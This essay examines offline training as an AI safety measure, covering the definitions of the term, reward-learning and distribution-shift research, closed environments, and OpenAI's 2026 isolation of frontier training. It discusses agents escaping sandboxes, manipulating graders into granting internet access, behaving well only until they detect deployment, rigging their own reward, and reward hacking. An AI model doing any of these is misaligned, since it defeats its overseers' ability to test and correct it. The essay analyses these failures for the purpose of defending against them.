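# Offline training as a safety method: testing before release against learning by experiment

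## What offline training means

Offline training means training an AI system so that its actions have no effect outside the training setup. The system learns from existing records, or by acting inside a simulator or a stored copy of part of the world. People can test the result before anyone depends on it. The alternative is live training, in which the system learns from actions that affect real people, computer systems or websites.

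Engineers often train systems offline for reasons that have little to do with safety. *MintAct* (2026), a paper on software that operates digital devices, points out, for instance, that stored copies of websites respond without network delay and don't block automated visitors. The safety argument is that a system that forms a harmful plan during offline training cannot carry it out in the outside world. This argument now influences industry practice. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training.

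The word "offline" has at least three meanings in the literature, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what a developer has promised.

### A hospital that wants treatment advice

Suppose a hospital wants software that recommends treatments for patients with severe infections. Every hour, the software receives the patient's blood pressure, temperature, laboratory results and a list of the drugs given so far. It then recommends an action, such as raising the dose, ordering a scan or waiting.

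The software contains a neural network, which is a formula whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training automatically changes the weights, a little at a time, so that the outputs score better on some measure. Here, training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Researchers write it π(a | s), the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The state is the description of the patient, and the action is the recommendation, assuming for simplicity that the doctors follow it.

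Treatment comes in sequences, and this makes it awkward to grade one recommendation at a time. A drug that lifts blood pressure now may damage the kidneys two days later. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such sequences. It needs a reward, a number that arrives after each action and measures how well things are going. The hospital might set the reward to 1 when a patient goes home alive, to −1 when a patient dies, and to 0 at every hour in between. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

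J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive hours, and E is the average over all the ways a patient's stay could go while the policy π chooses the treatments. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a recovery 100 hours away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Somebody has to choose the reward, and they can choose badly. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, discusses recommendation software that maximises the time people spend on a site, although they presumably came for something else. Similarly, a hospital that rewarded early discharge would get a policy that sends sick people home. Offline training doesn't correct a mistaken reward by itself, since the reward is the same wherever training takes place,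 but it does give the hospital a chance to notice the mistake before it harms a patient.

Reinforcement learning ordinarily runs as a loop. The policy receives a state and outputs an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the training procedure uses that record to adjust the policy's weights. Then the adjusted policy acts again. Researchers call these records on-policy data because the current policy produces them.

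At the start of training, the network's recommendations for treating infections are close to random. Running the training loop on a real ward would mean giving the first patients close-to-random treatment and continuing to experiment on later ones. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use medicine as an example for this reason in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the standard tutorial on the subject. They write that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and that using a half-trained one would be out of the question. They suggest learning from treatment histories instead, with the physicians' past decisions as the actions.

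### One word, three questions

When somebody says that a hospital trained its system offline, the statement could be an answer to any of these questions:

1. Who produces the training data, the learner or someone else?
2. Do the learner's actions during training affect anything outside?
3. Do the weights go on changing after the test?

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "offline" to describe where the training data comes from. Levine and colleagues define offline reinforcement learning as learning from a fixed dataset produced by some other policy, possibly an unknown one. The learner does not interact with the environment until training is over. For the hospital, the dataset is a file of past cases, where each entry records a state, the action a doctor took, the reward and the state that followed.

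Older terms for the same idea are less precise. "Off-policy" learning can use records from any policy, including earlier versions of the learner, but the learner usually keeps collecting new records too. "Batch" learning sometimes means learning from a single fixed file and sometimes from a series of files, with new data collected in between. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, avoids this ambiguity by reserving "offline" for learning from one fixed dataset with no further collection.

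People who worry about what a powerful system might do during training care about its effects on the outside world. It matters a great deal to them whether a patient received the drug because the learner was trying something out, and much less whether a doctor or the learner chose the action in a given record. The question covers only training, since any useful system affects the world once people use it.

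Engineers who keep a service running also care whether the model stays the same after they have checked it. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for developers, uses "offline training" as a synonym for static training, in which the developer trains a model once and then serves that same model for a while. "Online training" means continual or frequent retraining. One advantage the course lists for static training is ample opportunity to verify the model before release. The disadvantage is that the model can become stale. The course gives the example of a model trained on flower sales from July and August, which works well for months and then makes terrible predictions around Valentine's Day. A hospital that trained a model on summer admissions should expect similar trouble in the influenza season, and no test on summer patients would reveal it.

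A frozen system is one whose weights no longer change, and one can be sure that the version tested is the version in use only if the system is frozen. But a system can be frozen regardless of how it learned. If a hospital let a program experiment on patients for a year and then fixed its weights, the program would be "offline" in Google's sense but not at all offline in the safety sense.

The essay *breaking down the training deployment dichotomy*, from the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a more general version of this complaint. People tend to group together properties that can occur separately. They picture training as a phase in which weights change, mistakes do little harm and the model is sealed off from the world, and deployment as the opposite on every count. In practice, developers may keep updating a model that is already in service, and a robot can wreck itself while still learning.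 The essay also mentions WebGPT, an OpenAI model that had access to the real web during training. It recommends saying which property an argument depends on, and that seems like good advice for the term "offline" too.

### Five ways of training

The table gives the answers for five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who produces the training data? | Do the learner's actions affect anything outside? | Do the weights change after the test? | Kind of training |
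|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining on stored text | Someone else: the writers of the text | No | No, if the developer freezes the model | Fixed-data |
| Preference tuning on fixed pairs of answers | Someone else: whoever wrote and ranked the answers | No | No, if the developer freezes the model | Fixed-data |
| Reinforcement learning in a simulator or stored web | The learner, by acting inside the copy | No, as long as the seal holds | No, if the developer freezes the model | Closed-environment |
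| Reinforcement learning with live tools | The learner, by acting on real systems | Yes | No, if the developer freezes the model | Live |
| Learning from users after release | The learner and its users together | Yes | Yes | Live |

Fixed-data training is learning only from records that already exist. Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, is the largest example. The model guesses the next piece of a stored text, and the training software compares the guess with what the author wrote and adjusts the weights slightly. The guess is not used for anything else. Preference tuning, which usually comes later, uses pairs of answers to the same request with the better one marked, and makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. The hospital's counterpart would be a file in which senior doctors had compared two treatment plans for each old case.

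"Someone else" in the table can include an earlier version of the same system. If last year's model wrote the answers, this year's model still does not affect what the file contains. Many preference-tuning setups are borderline cases because the model writes new answers during training. If another program grades them inside a sealed setup, this counts as closed-environment training. If people grade them, the model's output reaches those people, so the training strictly speaking has a small live element. How much that matters depends on what the graders do with what they read.

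Closed-environment training lets the system learn from its own actions inside a simulator or a stored copy of the world, with no effects outside. The hospital might write a program that imitates patients. A developer of web-browsing software might copy the websites, as in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), where agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) practise entirely within the copies. The "no" in this row, unlike the one for stored text, depends on the environment staying isolated, because the learner is choosing and carrying out actions.

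An agent that trains with live tools can affect the outside world while it is still learning. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained a small web agent by reinforcement learning on real websites, using about 2,200 tasks, because fixed collections of demonstrations are expensive to make and cover only a little of a changing web. The agent succeeded on 67% of tasks in a live web benchmark, outperforming earlier open systems of similar or larger size. This result makes live training attractive, but the method also has hazards. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, list unintended purchases, account changes and data submissions among the irreversible things an agent may do while learning on the live web, and a treatment program learning on a real ward could do much more serious harm.

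The weights column differs from the others. In the first four rows, the answer depends on what the developer decides after training, whatever the method. The method itself determines the answer only for learning from users after release, because its purpose is to change the weights.

### "Online" in a sealed room

The two meanings of "offline" conflict in the row on simulators. The hospital's patient simulator could run on a computer with no network connection. The policy gives a simulated patient a high dose, the simulator computes the next blood pressure and a reward, the weights change, and the new policy tries something else on the next simulated patient. This is online reinforcement learning by the definition in Levine and colleagues, because the learner produces its own data during training, but it is offline in the safety sense because no real patient is involved.

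Levine and colleagues treat simulators as a rival to offline methods. Researchers in robotics and self-driving cars often train a policy in simulation and then move it into a real machine. Levine and colleagues see the popularity of this approach as a sign that learning from existing records doesn't work well enough, because if it did, there would often be no need to build the simulators. The two approaches are similar in terms of safety, since both keep the learner's actions away from the real world during training.

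Papers on web agents show how confusing these terms can be. Ding and colleagues trained a language model to predict how a web page changes after a click or a typed word, then let an agent practise on the predicted pages. They call this "online reinforcement learning", although their method section says the procedure eliminates live web interaction during training. (Their introduction also mentions mixing in some real interaction, so the setup may not have been fully offline.) Yang and colleagues include a table of earlier work that lists one system's method as "Online curriculum RL" and its training environment as a self-hosted web. The caption describes self-hosted webs as "offline web stacks". The system is therefore online by its method and offline by its environment, and both labels are correct.

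Other papers avoid this confusion by not using "online" and "offline" to describe the environment. *TimeWarp* (2026), which studies how web agents cope when sites change, sorts environments into simulated ones and the live web. That division matches fairly well whether an agent's actions have outside effects, and it is close to the one between closed-environment and live training. A reader who sees "online RL" in a technical report needs to know what the environment was before judging the risk. The same is true of "offline", which may mean only that the developer stopped updating the model on release day.

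### The price of the wall

A learner trained offline cannot test its estimates by acting on the world. Suppose the hospital's records show that doctors nearly always gave drug A to the sickest patients, and the network estimates that drug B would have served them better. A careful trial on a ward could settle the matter, but fixed data cannot, unless some doctor happened to try drug B. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains, a learner in this position does not know the consequences of actions that nobody took. Levine and colleagues add that if the dataset contains no examples of the best outcomes, finding the way to them may be impossible, and that no algorithm can fix this, because exploration is outside the algorithm's control. A simulator lets the learner give drug B to as many simulated patients as it likes, but it holds only what its builders knew or could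 extract from the same records, so if they were wrong about drug B, the simulated trials will repeat their error. Copies of websites have a milder form of the same limit. *Weblica* (2026), whose stored pages are used to train web agents, acknowledges that they are static snapshots that miss later updates and much of the complexity of live sites.

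## How offline training keeps plans from being carried out

Offline training stops a learner from running experiments, and the same restriction stops it from doing damage. In *Is keeping AI "in the box" during training enough?*, a question on LessWrong, tgb (2021) argues that a language model in training can only complete a text well or badly. Threats and deception earn it nothing during training and may lower its score, so tgb asks how the model could come to use them after release.

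That question runs two claims together. One is that a bad plan can do no harm during training. The other is that training removes the tendency to make bad plans. The claim about harm is much easier to defend, and it rests on four premises:

1. During training, the system's outputs reach only a grader, which may be a program or a person.
2. A harmful plan therefore does no damage, and it leaves a record.
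3. Overseers who read the record can correct the system or refuse to release it.
4. The version that people use is the version that the overseers tested.

If all four conditions hold, no plan takes effect in the outside world before somebody has had a chance to stop it. The argument doesn't assume that the training went well.

The hospital's software loses a point for every death. If the policy tries transferring simulated patients to another hospital, and the simulator doesn't count deaths there, training will favour transferring anyone who is about to die. Had the policy learned this on a real ward, families would have discovered it. In the simulator, a burst of transfers among the sickest patients appears in the log, and no real patient has been moved. The hospital can then change the reward so that deaths elsewhere count, and train the policy again.

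### What each premise needs

Premise 1 requires complete isolation. OpenAI still gives its isolated models browsers and coding tools, but inside an environment that holds stored web pages. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company as saying that models can use this material "without risk of affecting external systems". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company also restricts which agents may communicate with each other, and that it presents these measures as temporary until better safeguards justify wider access. OpenAI's own test agents found ways out of the virtual machines meant to hold them, so the company doesn't assume the isolation will hold. ETV Bharat quotes it as saying that large-scale attacks on its own defences are now part of its safety cases, the arguments it uses to decide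 whether training can go ahead securely.

Premise 2 holds only if the log is complete and the plan shows up in what the system does. The transfers showed up as soon as the policy began making them, but a plan to behave well now and differently later produces nothing unusual to record. A long training run can also generate far more text than people can read, so in practice overseers rely on other programs to search it, and the premise then depends on how well those programs search.

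Premise 3 requires overseers who recognise harm and are willing to miss a release date over it. They also have to correct the fault itself, which is harder than removing the symptom. If the hospital only penalised transfers, the policy might start sending dying patients home, because they would count as having left alive and the policy would receive the full reward of 1.

Premise 4 holds only if the weights are frozen and the instructions, the tools and whatever the system stores between tasks also stay the same.

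### A teacher out of reach

Offline training can also prevent a learner from influencing its own training data, because the learner cannot act on the source of that data.

This matters most when the reward comes from people. Designers often can't write down a good reward, so they have the system learn one from human answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while pursuing it. In its running example, a child asks a parent which career to follow, and the answer depends on which parent the child asks. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points under the banker reward, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward, because the banker reward is easier to earn.

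Now suppose that the mother will certainly say "banker", that the father will certainly say "doctor", and that asking the mother costs one point whatever the answer. The scores are:

| | If banking is the right career | If medicine is the right career |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father earns one point more than asking the mother in both columns. An agent that maximises its expected reward will still ask the mother, because her answer gives it the easier goal, in the left-hand column, and a reward of 9. Asking the father would get it only 1.

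Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. Let h be a history of actions and observations, and let E[R | h] be the average reward function that the agent ends up with after that history. The process is unriggable if the sum

Σₕ P(h | π) · E[R | h]

comes out the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onwards. The child's process fails, since one policy yields the banker's reward and another yields the doctor's.

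A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the world fix the reward and the agent's actions only reveal those facts. If the two parents always agreed, asking either one would only reveal their shared answer. The paper uses an agent that is about to play chess to show why the stricter condition is useful. A coin toss will decide which colour the agent plays, and it normally earns its reward when that colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns its reward when the other colour wins. The process is unriggable because the agent has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it swaps. But if it swaps, it is rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

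The researchers then trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. A standard agent learned its reward from whichever parent it reached first. For a comparison agent, the researchers defined the reward as whatever the mother would say if asked, and they treated that as the correct reward. They ran each setup 1,000 times.

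| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Its reward as it counted it | Its correct reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walk to the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

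The middle row is the worrying one. If the agent asks nobody, its reward is an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, and half of 10 is still a high reward. Asking would replace the mixture with the reward for the doctor career, so the agent learns not to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues compare the remedy to an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago cannot change it, but if the message will go in an hour from now, the agent can write its own. Fixed-data training sets the reward beforehand. Once the hospital's senior doctors have finished ranking old treatment plans, no recommendation that the software makes in training can change the rankings. Closed-environment training has this advantage only if the grader is fixed too. If doctors score the software's answers while it practises on simulated patients, those answers can still influence how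 the doctors grade.

Preventing an agent from influencing its own learning process means settling a great deal in advance because, as the paper acknowledges, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Doctors who realise halfway through that their rankings were wrong have to stop and start again. The paper proposes defining the reward as what people would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. That lets later information count, but somebody has to work out what would have happened and define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. The experiments are tiny, with twelve squares and two possible rewards. They show that an ordinary learning algorithm can fail in this way, but not how often a large model would.

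### Changing the data instead of learning from it

A learner can improve its score by changing its data as well as by changing its reward. Suppose a news site scores its software on how well it predicts clicks. The software can get better at predicting, or it can make the readers more predictable, for instance by driving away those with varied tastes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second method in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would raise the score but the learner behaves as if it weren't there. Offline training hides this incentive because nothing the learner does in training changes who visits the site, so training never adjusts the weights to favour driving readers away.

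Two tests check how easily a learner starts responding to such a hidden incentive, and both are simple enough for any failure to be obvious. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, which makes later predictions easier. The other test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but gains it a full point next turn. The training rule counts only the current turn, so the learner should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it is responding to an incentive that the designers meant to hide.

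Ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, although the reward had not changed. This was partly because a learner whose earlier moves had improved its own situation scored well and was copied. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past results, failed even without population-based training, cooperating on roughly 80–90% of turns in three runs out of five. Its current move usually matched its last one, so cooperation tended to coincide with good scores.

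The third experiment simulated a news site where readers who liked the top article came back more often. Showing readers a topic also raised their interest in it, so some shift in interests was inevitable. Over 20 trials, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it also made this shift larger and faster. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that the problem grows with competence. The researchers also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This remedy brought behaviour close to normal in most versions of the two simple tests but did not work on the simulated news site.

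Krueger and colleagues mention offline training as a common way of hiding these incentives, but call it "potentially brittle" if practitioners don't understand what could bring them out. A hospital could bring them out without noticing if it trained six versions of its software entirely offline, tried each on a different ward, kept the one with the best survival figures and repeated the process every few months. Although no version would learn from live patients, the selection would be based on their results, so it would favour a version that improved its figures by discouraging the admission of very sick people.

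Gilbert and colleagues make a related claim about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. They argue that a policy trained on a fixed dataset is less prone to it because it cannot explore and gather its own data, and that one can judge from the dataset how much hacking is possible. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it doesn't extend to simulators, where a learner can explore without limit. The simulated transfers came from that kind of exploration. Training on fixed data can also overestimate the reward for actions that rarely appear in the data.

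They caution that a policy that cannot learn after release is more exposed to drift, meaning changes in its surroundings, including those caused by its own use. They therefore want the documentation for such a system to include a plan for continuous monitoring for mismatches between the old data and the current world.

### Graders are part of the world

Premise 1 assumes that the system's output affects nothing beyond the grader. That may well be true if the grader is a program that returns a number, but a person who reads the output also talks to colleagues and may have a say in what the company releases. Someone replying to tgb points out that people are likely to read the log files of a powerful system, and that the system might convince them to give it internet access.

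Training could even encourage this. If people's approval produces the reward, changing what people approve of is one way to earn more reward. Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, an essay about training under a human overseer, explains how delayed scoring increases this risk. Some plans can only be judged by their results, so the overseer waits before giving a score. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that the best-scoring plan compromises the overseer's judgment, for example by getting a more agreeable person into the job.

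Nobody carries out the plan during offline training, so it can influence the grader only through its text. The text could still manipulate the grader, and Arbital suggests two precautions that would help. A second AI can help the overseer check whether a proposal would damage his ability to evaluate it. The scores can also be set so that manipulation has a lower expected score than honesty unless it almost always succeeds. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9, successful manipulation scores 1 and detected manipulation scores −1. If manipulation succeeds with probability p, its expected score is 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.9 only when p is above 0.95. If honest answers scored just 0.2, manipulation would need to succeed only more than 60% of the time. Because the scheme depends on honest answers scoring well, the essay suggests grading each answer against the best alternative the AI can propose,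 so that a decent answer to a hard question still scores highly.

I expect the second AI to be the weaker of the two precautions, because such a check doesn't help if both systems share a blind spot. The simplest protection, where the task allows it, is to have a fixed program do the grading.

### Behaviour that depends on the wall

A system may also behave differently once its actions have effects. Charlie Steiner describes a system that waits for a sign that training is over, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that takes too much computation to solve during training. tgb objects that training penalises escape attempts and so selects systems that don't make them. Steiner answers that training rewards a general ability to model the world because it is useful, and that this ability may extend to plans that depend on whether the system is in training. He compares this to human reasoning,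 which evolved because it helped people reproduce and which people then used to invent condoms.

In another reply, Donald Hobson identifies the underlying difficulty. Training depends only on what a system does in training, so it cannot distinguish a system that always behaves well from one that behaves well only there. Which kind emerges depends on which the training procedure finds more easily, and nobody in the discussion claims to have settled that. Since the discussion in 2021, evidence that models can recognise tests has made the worry more concrete. The difficulty does not affect the claim about harm during training, but it undermines the inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour in use.

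Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes a way to remove the difference between training and use. After release, the system makes each decision as usual, and a random draw then determines whether a person will evaluate that decision and add it to the training data. If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot tell which decisions will be used for training, so it has no basis for treating them differently.

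The guarantee covers behaviour in general, so a single disastrous act could still get through. If people check a random 1% of decisions, a harmful one has a 99% chance of going ahead unchecked. Under the proposal, the system also learns continuously from the checked cases, which conflicts with premise 4 because its weights no longer match those the overseers tested. A developer could instead freeze the weights and use the random checks only to decide whether to withdraw the system. That would preserve the tested version but give up the continual correction the essay proposes.

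### What kind of system comes out

The wall limits what a system can do during training, whatever the system is learning behind it. The choice of tasks may matter as much for what happens after release. One speculative proposal ranks four training regimes, from the safest and most difficult to the easiest and most dangerous:

1. A language model learns to answer questions correctly.
2. An agent learns limited tasks, such as games, by reinforcement learning.
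3. An agent learns general tasks in large simulations over long periods.
4. Agents learn by competing with one another.

A system trained only to answer questions has no experience of acting and may not pursue goals at all. Long, open-ended simulations reward large-scale goals, and competition can reward deception. The same features make these simulations and competitions better at producing general ability, since rivals keep setting each other harder problems. All of these kinds of training could run entirely offline, so a developer who says only that training was offline has left out important information about the result.

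The proposal is to start with the dangerous regimes and move to safer ones as the system becomes more capable. It relies on guesses that the main difficulty with the safer regimes is getting started, and that a system will lose the bad habits it picked up earlier. The second guess looks especially doubtful, since a system that has learned to deceive its rivals might keep the skill. Critics also question how safe the first regime is. Good answers about advertising, for example, require a model of human psychology and some ability to plan for profit. Language-model developers have mostly used the opposite order, starting with stored text and adding reinforcement learning on tasks later.

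### Memory, and the case for never stopping

A system with frozen weights can still behave differently over time if it keeps notes. The policy π(a | s) stays the same, but the notes are part of the state s, and after six months they may have put the system in states that no test included. The hospital could clear the notes after each patient, or test the software with long histories already loaded. If it updates the weights, it has a new version that needs a new test. These measures work as long as someone enforces them, but they make the system less useful, because a hospital would want it to remember patients and learn from them.

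Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, think the problem is more fundamental than memory. A system's actions change the situations it meets next, so after release it may face situations unlike any in its training. They give the example of software that imitates a sales representative writing to clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients will need. They conclude that training should never end, and that the system should keep learning from a human demonstrator while asking for help less and less often.

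Their imitator keeps a large collection of possible models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how well it fits what the demonstrator has done so far. At each step it takes the models with substantial weight and gives every action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

π_imitator(a) = min over the top models of π_model(a)

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its top models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator lets the demonstrator decide. Suppose one model of a doctor gives a 70% chance of waiting and a 30% chance of raising the dose, while another gives 50% to each. The imitator waits 50% of the time, raises the dose 30% of the time, and asks the doctor the other 20%. As long as the true model is among the top ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself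 than the doctor is to take it.

In a toy test, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only about three steps in eight required a recommendation, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of those steps.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, and that requests for help become rarer over time. But the bounds are loose. A parameter α sets how small a model's weight can be before the imitator ignores it, and the limit on requests grows with 1/α³. With the toy test's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights for all the models, the limit is more than 10⁵⁰, which is too high to be useful for a run of 32,768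 steps. The imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. The proofs also assume that the true demonstrator is among the models under consideration, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings.

The hospital's choice depends partly on what it wants from the software. The imitator suits a hospital that wants its doctors' current practice at lower cost and can keep a doctor on call. It can't discover that drug B works better than anything the doctors prescribe, because it only acts as they might. An outside examiner would also have no finished version to test. Freezing the imitator would preserve some of its protection, because it could still hand over to a doctor whenever its models gave different answers. But it would keep asking about the same unfamiliar cases for as long as it stayed in use.

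## Building a closed environment to train in

Cohen and colleagues would let the learner act in the real world, with a person on call. A developer who doesn't want that has to give the learner a substitute for the world. The substitute must take the current state s and the learner's action a, and return a reward and a next state s′. Researchers write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of s′ given s and a. On a real ward, the patient's body determines s′, but in a closed environment s′ has to come from written rules, a recording, or a predictive model.

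### Rules written by hand

In a hand-written simulator, programmers spell out what they believe about cause and effect. The hospital's simulator might contain this line for blood pressure:

b′ = b + k · dose − 2 + noise

Here b is the pressure now and b′ is the pressure an hour later. The number k measures how strongly a patient responds to each unit of the drug, and the infection lowers the pressure by 2 every hour. If k is 4, two units raise a pressure of 60 to about 66. If the doctors want at least 65, the policy will learn that two units are enough.

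A simulator like this lets the learner practise emergencies that happen once a year on a real ward. The learner can also treat the same simulated patient once with drug A and once with drug B, which nobody can do with a real patient. But the results depend on the equations. If people who have been ill for several days respond half as strongly, k is 2 for them, and two units bring them only to 62.

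Anything the programmers leave out of a simulator has no effect in it. If the simulator doesn't model the kidneys, a drug that damages them two days later looks harmless. Simulated relatives never refuse a treatment unless a programmer has written a rule for it.

Engineers who train robots in simulation often protect against wrong numbers by varying them, a technique called domain randomisation. If k ranges from 2 to 4 across simulated patients, no single dose suits everyone, so the policy does better if it learns to give a dose, check the response and adjust. This helps if the true value lies within the range, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing kidneys, because programmers can only vary what they have included.

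For some tasks, the closed environment matches the real one almost exactly. The rules of chess are the same everywhere, and a self-contained program gives the same output on a sealed computer as on a connected one. A learner that practises writing such programs therefore loses little by training offline.

### A stored copy of the web

To imitate the web, whose rules nobody could write by hand, a developer can record its pages. Software visits them in advance and saves what the servers send back. An index of the pages where each word occurs makes the collection searchable. When the learner clicks a link, the environment looks up the address and returns the saved page without contacting the live site.

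The recording works better for reading than for doing things. When the learner submits an order form, a live shop would check its stock, charge a card and generate a new page. The recording has that page only if somebody saved the result of the same order. To let the learner practise shopping, the developer has to build a working imitation of the shop, with its own database, so that orders change the imitation and nobody ships anything.

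ChatGPT's offline web search also relies on indexed and cached pages. On the product's help page, OpenAI recommends it for general research but advises against it for work that needs real-time information, guaranteed access to a particular address or evidence fit for an audit. The limits on freshness and availability apply to any stored copy of the web, including one used for training.

A learner can still train on old information if the grader's answers date from the same time. Suppose the task is to find the price of a train ticket. If the copy and the grader's answer both date from June, the learner can practise finding the June price, but it can't practise coping with a price that rises between the search and the booking.

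Missing pages can do more harm. Suppose a task requires ten particular pages and the copy holds 95% of the pages that tasks require. If the missing pages are random, the copy will hold all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). The developer can discard the impossible tasks, but the remaining ones will tend to need fewer pages, so the learner will get less practice at long searches.

### A model that plays the world

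A developer can also train a model to predict what happens next, as Ding and colleagues did with web pages. The hospital could train one on its file of past cases. The learner then acts, and the model predicts the response.

Unlike a recording, the model responds to every action. A language model can also write the replies of a client, a colleague or a worried relative, so the learner can practise conversations. But a reply can sound natural and still differ from what a real client would have written. Similarly, if no doctor ever gave drug B to the sickest patients, the hospital's model will still predict their blood pressure on it, and the prediction will look as plausible as any other. A policy can learn to exploit such errors, as it can when trained on fixed data.

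The table compares the three kinds of environment.

| Environment | What the learner can practise | Fresh facts | People's reactions | Outcomes nobody recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written simulator | Any action the rules cover, as often as needed | Only if programmers update the rules | Only those the programmers wrote in | Follow from the rules, which may be wrong |
| Stored web pages | Searching, reading and following links | None after the copying date | Only what people had already written | Missing, unless the developer builds a working imitation of the site |
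| Model that plays the world | Any action, including conversation | None after the model's own data end | Imitated | Guessed |

Developers can build a closed environment in which an agent searches stored pages, runs its code on a sealed computer and then discusses the result with a customer played by a language model.

### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI announced on 23 October 2026 that it had cut off its most advanced ("frontier") models from the live internet during training. The announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, calls the stored web that replaces it an "offline world". Models can still learn to browse, search and use applications there, according to the company's post on X, reproduced by ETV Bharat. Saved pages alone would not be enough for learning to use applications, and UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, citing TechCrunch,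 mentions simulated versions of the internet as well as cached copies.

OpenAI blocks internet access during training because it doesn't yet trust the alternatives. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as citing the current state of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), of monitoring and of the internet's own security. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports the company's view that a connection is useful for teaching a model to browse but also gives a capable, misaligned model the opportunity to affect systems outside the company's control. OpenAI points out that the risk is greater in training than in ordinary use because models in development may not have finished their safety training.

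Isolation at OpenAI has failed more than once, most recently in September 2026, and the company strengthened it before resuming frontier training on 1 October. EdexLive adds that the limits on what an agent can reach must now hold even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past them. This standard is much stricter than preventing accidental access, and it allows for the possibility that training may have produced a system that tries to get out.

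Some connections have been hard to remove. After the first failure, in July, OpenAI reduced the routes by which a model might reach the internet but kept some for metrics (measurements engineers use to follow a training run), logging (recording what happened) and authentication (checking who may use a service), according to Business Standard. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* likewise reports that complete isolation is not feasible for now, because some monitoring and testing processes need outside connections. This complicates the safety argument, which requires both a sealed environment and a complete record of what the learner does. If the record has to leave the environment, engineers must also secure the route it takes.

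OpenAI has given no date for ending this temporary policy, and Engadget notes that the company didn't explain which improvements to its safeguards would justify wider access. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a later decision to reconnect meets the condition. The company could fix this by naming a test in advance, such as a minimum share of planted misbehaviour that its monitors must catch.

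OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) restates the policy as part of a staged release. Models stay in sealed environments during the research stage. Employees then use them for practical work, and finally the public gets access, with a safety review between stages. During training, OpenAI relies most heavily on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. As a model gains access to more of the world, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. OpenAI also says that isolation alone is not enough for highly capable models.

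The November statement describes barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Read literally, this conflicts with the October reports that some outside connections remain. OpenAI may have since removed those connections, or the statement may describe only what a model can reach, and the staff's tools may use separate, guarded routes.

### What the wall has cost OpenAI

The fullest account of the costs and delays predates the October announcement. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI writes that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The post describes what stopped but doesn't give a monetary figure.

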